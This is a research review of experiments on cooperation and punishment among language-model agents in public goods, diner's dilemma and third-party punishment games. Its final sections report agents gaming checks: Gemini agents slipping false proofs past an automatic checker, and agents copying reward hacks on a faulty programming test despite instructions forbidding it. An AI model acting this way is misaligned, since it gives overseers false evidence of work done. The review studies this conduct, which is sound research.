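Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, let agents choose whether to play under sanctions. Seven agents running the same model play 15 rounds. In each round, every agent joins one of two groups and decides how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. The program multiplies each group's contributions by 1.6 and divides the total equally among that group's members. In one of the groups, members can then spend up to 20 further tokens on punishing or rewarding each other. Each token spent on punishment takes 3 from the target, and each token spent on reward gives the recipient 1. The agents see everyone's past choices and payoffs, but the program shuffles their names each round, so no agent can build a reputation.

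The design follows a 2006 experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach, in which people increasingly moved to the group with sanctions even if they had avoided it at first. The table compares those people with the models. A free rider here is an agent that contributes 5 tokens or fewer.

| | Mean contribution | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward | Free riders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
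| People | 18.3 | 93% by the end | 1.66 | Almost none by the end |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 51% |
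| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 69% |

The o1 and o3 models are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning does not by itself make agents more cooperative. In a group of seven, a contributor gets back only about 0.23 of each token it contributes. One o1-mini agent in the group without sanctions explained that it would therefore maximize its payoff by contributing nothing. Contributions among the o1-mini agents eventually fell to zero.

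The o3-mini results fit this account less well. At medium effort, the agents always chose the group with sanctions and never free-rode, but they kept contributing about half their tokens regardless of what happened. The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort come from a single run each, compared with five for the other models.

Every model rewarded more often than it punished, whereas people did the opposite. Self-interest doesn't easily explain this. If everyone else contributes in a group of seven, an agent gains 15.4 tokens by keeping its 20. The others can cancel that gain with about 5 tokens of punishment, spent only when somebody defects. Rewards would achieve the same only if they gave every contributor 15.4 tokens in every round. An agent that accepted these rewards and gave none would come out 15.4 tokens ahead, and because names were shuffled, the others couldn't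 single it out later to withhold rewards.

Rewards do have the advantage of not destroying earnings. The GPT-4o agents contributed 5 fewer tokens per round than the Llama agents but earned slightly more, 48.1 against 46.8. With contributions of 18.7, the Llama agents should have averaged 51.2. Each token of punishment removes 4 tokens from the group's earnings, so about one per agent per round would account for the 4.4-token shortfall.

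### Fines that did not raise contributions

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, had six Qwen 2.5 language models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, play ten rounds of the token game. In the human experiments he uses as a benchmark, punishment raised final-round contributions by about 12 tokens, from 3.0 to 15.2. Among the models, it lowered them by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens.

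| Model size (billions of parameters) | Final contribution without fines | Final contribution with fines | Extra punishment received per extra token contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 9.5 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 | 13.0 | 10.8 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 9.1 | −0.01 |
| 7 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 0.54 |
| 14 | 12.5 | 10.3 | 0.41 |
| 32 | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.25 |

A positive number in the last column means that agents who contributed more received more punishment. Three of the six models therefore punished antisocially, while the largest tended to punish low contributors. Much antisocial punishment by people looks like revenge, but agents that had just been fined did not punish noticeably more in the next round. Two of the three antisocial models were already fining high contributors in the first round, before anyone could have had a grievance. Teo warns that the pattern changed considerably with the wording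 of the prompt and needs replication.

The contrast with people arises partly because, without fines, human contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round, whereas the models' contributions stayed flat or rose slightly. Fines therefore had less decline to prevent among the models. Contributions could still have been higher, since the largest model ended at only 8 tokens.

The prompts may explain more, because the contribution prompts reproduced in the paper don't mention a punishment stage. If the agents received no others, they had no warning of fines when choosing a contribution, and could notice a fine only as lower earnings in their history. The Zurich students knew that fines were coming and adjusted in advance, so a fairer test would tell the agents too. Teo also acknowledges that his program recorded a zero whenever it could not read an agent's answer, so the agents probably tried to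 punish more than the results show.

To test whether the models were responding to the word "punishment" itself, Teo ran the same game with "deduction", "fee" and "points" instead. No label consistently raised or lowered contributions across models, and he concludes that the loss of tokens mattered rather than the word. But the labels did affect contributions within individual models. In the 14-billion-parameter model, final contributions ranged from 5.9 with "points" to 10.7 with "punishment", a larger difference than the one between playing with and without fines.

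### When the designer assigns the punishers

In the experiments described so far, the models chose whether to punish. Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, instead wrote a strategy into each agent's prompt. Their agents play the diner's dilemma, in which four diners agree to split the bill and each can order a cheap dish or a better, more expensive one. Ordering the expensive dish counts as defection because the others pay most of the extra cost.

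Eight agents, all running Llama-3-70B, start with one of four strategies adapted from Boyd and Richerson's 1992 model:

- **Punishers** cooperate and punish defectors.
- **Moralists** also punish anyone who fails to punish.
- **Easy-going cooperators** never punish.
- **Reluctant cooperators** defect until someone punishes them, then cooperate from then on.

After each meal, an agent may copy another, chosen at random. If their payoffs are π_A and π_B, agent A takes over B's strategy with probability

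1 / (1 + e^(−(π_B − π_A)))

An agent copies another agent 88 per cent of the time when its own payoff is 2 points lower, and half the time when their payoffs are equal. The table shows which strategies prevailed over ten meals.

| Penalty for the target and cost to the punisher | Starting with two reluctant cooperators | Starting with three reluctant cooperators |
|---|---|---|
| Not specified | Reluctant cooperators | Reluctant cooperators |
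| 3 and 1 | Punishers and moralists | Moralists |
| 6 and 1 | Moralists | Punishers and moralists |

When the prompt did not specify the penalty, the language model set the size of each one, and Warnakulasuriya and colleagues suspect that these penalties were too small to outweigh the gain from defecting. When they fixed the penalty at 3 or 6, the reluctant cooperators disappeared in both cases, so the results don't show that 6 works better than 3. Each cell of the table comes from a single run with eight agents, and a strategy that died out by chance could not return.

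The agents followed their assigned strategies almost perfectly, so the experiment tests whether a given penalty makes punishment spread, much like Tang's experiment with punishment by formula. It cannot show whether Llama would punish without an assigned strategy.

### Why do the results differ?

Much of the difference comes from whether the agents chose their own strategies. Warnakulasuriya's punishers were instructed to punish defectors, so they fined the right agents from the first meal. Teo's agents had to decide whom to fine, and often fined cooperators. In the experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, agents could avoid sanctions altogether, and o1-mini agents usually did.

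Instructions about motives also matter. Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, told 18 DeepSeek-V3 agents that they had no obligation to cooperate and should care only about their own utility. The agents produce and barter goods, and an agent that accepts a trade can take its partner's goods without delivering its own. Ng and Shen compared eight versions of this market over 200 rounds. After rounds 50, 100 and 150, they added programs that always defect. In one version, agents could punish each other anonymously at a 3-to-1 ratio.

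That version came last. Its honest agents earned an average of 685 points over the whole run, compared with 1,209 when agents could only talk to one another. In the best version, honest agents earned 1,556 because a neutral mediator carried out trades so that neither side could cheat.

Ng and Shen attribute the failure of punishment to second-order free riding. But if the agents had merely left punishing to others, the market with sanctions should have done about as well as the one without. Instead, it had 189 points to the other's 318 in the first 50 rounds, before any of the defecting programs had arrived. Perhaps the agents fined one another too much, or the threat of anonymous fines discouraged trade. Each version was run only once, so chance could also have contributed.

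Models can also behave very differently in the same game. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026), five agents played a public goods game for 20 rounds, and any contribution above zero counted as cooperation. Without communication or punishment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated 100 per cent of the time, DeepSeek V3 64 per cent, Grok 3 16 per cent and Qwen Plus never.

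Seyedin and colleagues then made one agent a manager, who could spend tokens to punish or reward the others at a ratio of 3 to 1. Cooperation rose to 100 per cent for Grok and to between 56 and 76 per cent for Qwen. The manager may have added little, because these agents could also send each other messages, and in another experiment messages alone had raised cooperation to 95 per cent for Grok and 62 per cent for Qwen. Seyedin and colleagues describe the result as enforcement rescuing defectors.

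Their mixed groups provide better evidence, because agents could communicate whether or not they had a manager. With an elected manager, nearly all agents cooperated. Without one, cooperation fell by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in every mixture that included Qwen, but by only half a point in the one mixture without Qwen. The power to punish seems to have helped mainly when a group contained an agent inclined to defect.

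All of these punishment games used models from 2024 and 2025. The results may not hold for the more capable models of late 2026, especially since models from the same period differed so much.

### Punishing unfair splits

Seeing whether an outsider will punish an unfair split tests concern for fairness more directly, because the outsider has lost nothing. *Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test on five models and 54 people. One player divides $30 with another. An observer holding $10 can accept the split or pay part of the $10 to wipe out the first player's share. Each observer judged 60 splits, which varied in how unequal they were and how much punishment cost.

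People punished less when the split was fairer or when punishing was more expensive. The two GPT models followed this pattern most closely, but punished the most unfair splits more often than people did. DeepSeek-V3 punished nearly all unfair splits, whatever it cost. Llama-3 punished often, but its decisions depended less on the fairness of the split and the cost of punishing. Qwen-2.5 rarely punished.

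Fehr and Schmidt's formula can help show what motive would produce the human pattern. Suppose the first player keeps $25 and gives $5, and the observer has $10 and can pay $2 to punish. If the observer's β is zero, accepting is worth 10 − 7.5α and punishing is worth 8, so an observer with an α above 0.27 would punish. If the split is $15 each, both players are still $5 ahead of the observer. Accepting is then worth 10 − 5α and punishing is worth 8 − 3.5α, so an observer with an α above 1.33 would punish a player who split the money fairly, just for being richer.

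The GPT models generally did not punish fair splits. Mild envy could explain this, but so could a rule against unfair offers that doesn't depend on the observer's own position. A strong dislike of having less than others, like the α of 5 that worked best in Harvest, would not explain it.

The prompts make it harder to compare the agents with people. Zhou and colleagues gave each of their 104 agents a profile with an age, an income and levels of traits such as empathy and social responsibility, so an agent that punished may have been playing the character in its profile. Agents may also have been playing their characters when they read that others had received recognition for the same good deed and they had not. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 agents then rated themselves 25 to 32 per cent less willing to help, but they were only choosing a number on a seven-point scale and gave nothing up.

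### A preference or an imitation of people?

Some researchers have tried to measure the dislike of inequality from how models play. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, studied Gemini agents that chose how much to produce in a shared market or how much to bid for a shared resource. The agents often mentioned fairness in their reasoning. Yao and colleagues modelled what agent *i* was maximizing as

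Vᵢ = πᵢ + θᵢ · Σⱼ πⱼ − (γᵢ/2) · Σⱼ (xᵢ − xⱼ)²

where π is an agent's payoff (for the other agents, as estimated by agent *i*) and *x* its action. The weight θ measures concern for the others' payoffs. The term with γ encourages agents to act alike, which Yao and colleagues say also leads to fairer allocations.

But the γ term penalizes differences in actions, not payoffs. In the production game, an agent earns bx − xX, where *x* is its own production, *b* is the value it places on each unit, and *X* is total production. If two agents with values of 10 and 4 each produce 1 unit, they earn 8 and 2. The γ term is zero because their actions match, even though one earns four times as much as the other.

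Yao and colleagues also found that γ dropped to zero in the last round, and whenever matching the other agent became too expensive. The agents noted in their reasoning that punishing a deviation was pointless with no rounds left. An agent that disliked inequality for its own sake would still dislike it in the last round, so γ looks more like a way to deter the other agent from deviating. The cooperative version of the prompts also encouraged this, with an explanation of how lower bids would benefit everyone and an instruction to punish exploitation.

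In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) use a utility function with separate weights for an agent's own payoff, others' payoffs, inequality and environmental outcomes. They estimate these weights together with ways an agent might fall short of its own aims, such as planning only one step ahead or repeating its last move out of habit. If they estimated only the weights, a model that plans badly could appear selfish, or one that misjudges its partner could appear generous.

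In one study, language models with 24 personas played three social dilemmas: a public goods game, a collective-risk game, and a shared-resource game. They also took 15 standard tests of preferences, some of which target inequality. The preference weights from these tests did not consistently predict how the models played, although a behavioural model fitted to one game had some success in predicting play in the others. An agent that picks equal splits on a questionnaire may therefore not act on that preference when equality conflicts with its own earnings.

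Economists infer a stable preference from choices that stay consistent when irrelevant details change. Buchanan and Foster applied this standard to attitudes to risk in twelve models. The models ranked investments consistently, and all were risk-averse. But moving an option within the list, or adding a plainly worse one, could change how strongly a model preferred one of the others. A dislike of inequality might be similarly sensitive to such changes, but choices about risk can't establish that.

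Teo's experiments support the view that models repeat what people usually do in a given kind of game. His largest model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end than when it lasted ten rounds, as standard game theory predicts. Yet telling the model that it had reached the final round made almost no difference. He argues that the model recognizes the type of game and retrieves a suitable level of cooperation, without working out what each round requires.

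Learning from human text doesn't rule out a preference, since people also learn their ideas of fairness from others. Buchanan and Foster's retrained model reliably acted on a risk attitude that its designers had chosen. A tendency counts as a preference if it continues to guide choices in unfamiliar situations. By that standard, the work of Abels and colleagues suggests that models have some stable social preferences, but the evidence that they dislike inequality is weaker. None of the punishment games tests models with random incomes, as Dawes and colleagues tested people.

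Equal outcomes don't show that agents mind inequality either. The most equal version of Ng and Shen's market had a Gini coefficient of only 0.07, even though its agents had instructions to care only about themselves. Outcomes were that equal because an outside regulator automatically fined and suspended agents for defecting.

### Reporting cheats without the power to punish

Agents that work together on real tasks face a different kind of free rider. *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind study by Paglieri and colleagues in which 100 Gemini agents tried to prove 71 mathematical statements. The agents shared a library of finished proofs and could communicate through a message board and private messages. Once the automatic checker accepted a proof, no other agent could claim that problem.

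The agents had solved 37 problems properly when one of them found a way to get false proofs past the checker. The method spread through the group in about 27 minutes, and agents cheated on all 34 remaining problems. Nine agents cheated readily, and five more followed the rules at first but later cheated. Another 24 reported the cheating, and 62 never noticed it.

The instructions forbade cheating but did not ask agents to report it. Some of the agents that reported it also tested suspicious proofs, warned others or suggested repairs to the checker. A few argued that the cheaters should lose their credit and that the problems should be reopened. But the agents had no way to penalize anyone or remove a false proof, and nobody was reading their reports as they came in.

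The agents' reasons for objecting are unclear. One agent discovered the cheating after losing a difficult problem to a cheater, so its complaint could reflect either resentment at falling behind or respect for the rules. It stopped work until someone restored the integrity of the system, which is one of the few ways an agent with no power to fine others can refuse to go along with defectors. The study can't show whether penalties would have stopped the cheating.

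### Does rejecting a cheat stop others from copying it?

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested something closer to a penalty. In 17 experiments, about 20,000 agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test that a correct solution would fail. The instructions told them not to cheat to pass the test and let them report that the task was impossible. Only 7 per cent of agents cheated when working alone, compared with 94 per cent of those in teams who had seen a teammate's cheat accepted.

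Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. In another, Vaid added a line to the shared record stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheat. This reduced copying from 96 to 68 per cent. Because the line included both the reversal and the penalty, the experiment can't separate their effects.

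The other cheat's penalty may have done little to deter the agent reading about it, because that agent lost nothing itself. The record also showed the agent how to pass the faulty test. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat spreads partly because agents treat acceptance as permission and partly because it gives them a method that works. Rejecting the cheat removes the permission, but agents can still see the method. Public punishment could have the same drawback if it teaches others how to commit the offence.

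Warnings worked better when they came early. When agents could see one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 cheated. One warning from an honest teammate reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But in an experiment where the record already showed the cheat as accepted, 82 per cent of agents still cheated after a warning. The agents in the DeepMind study may have had so little success because they could raise the alarm only after the checker had accepted the false proofs.

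The cheating also carried over to new problems, mostly within a conversation. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on the next problem 70 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for agents that had not. A fresh agent given only the first agent's notes cheated 39 per cent of the time. The parameters were the same in all cases, so most of what the agents had learned was in the conversation's text.

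Not every model copied its teammates. In Vaid's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) found much less peer influence across seven models. Overall, 63 per cent of agents cheated with a silent teammate, 56 per cent with an honest one and 66 per cent with one that encouraged deviance. These averages combine very different models, several of which cheated either almost always or never.

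DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most easily influenced. It cheated 78 per cent of the time with a silent teammate, 45 per cent with an honest one and 98 per cent with a deviant one. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated every time and never opened the team chat, so it would not have seen a warning or news of another agent's punishment there.
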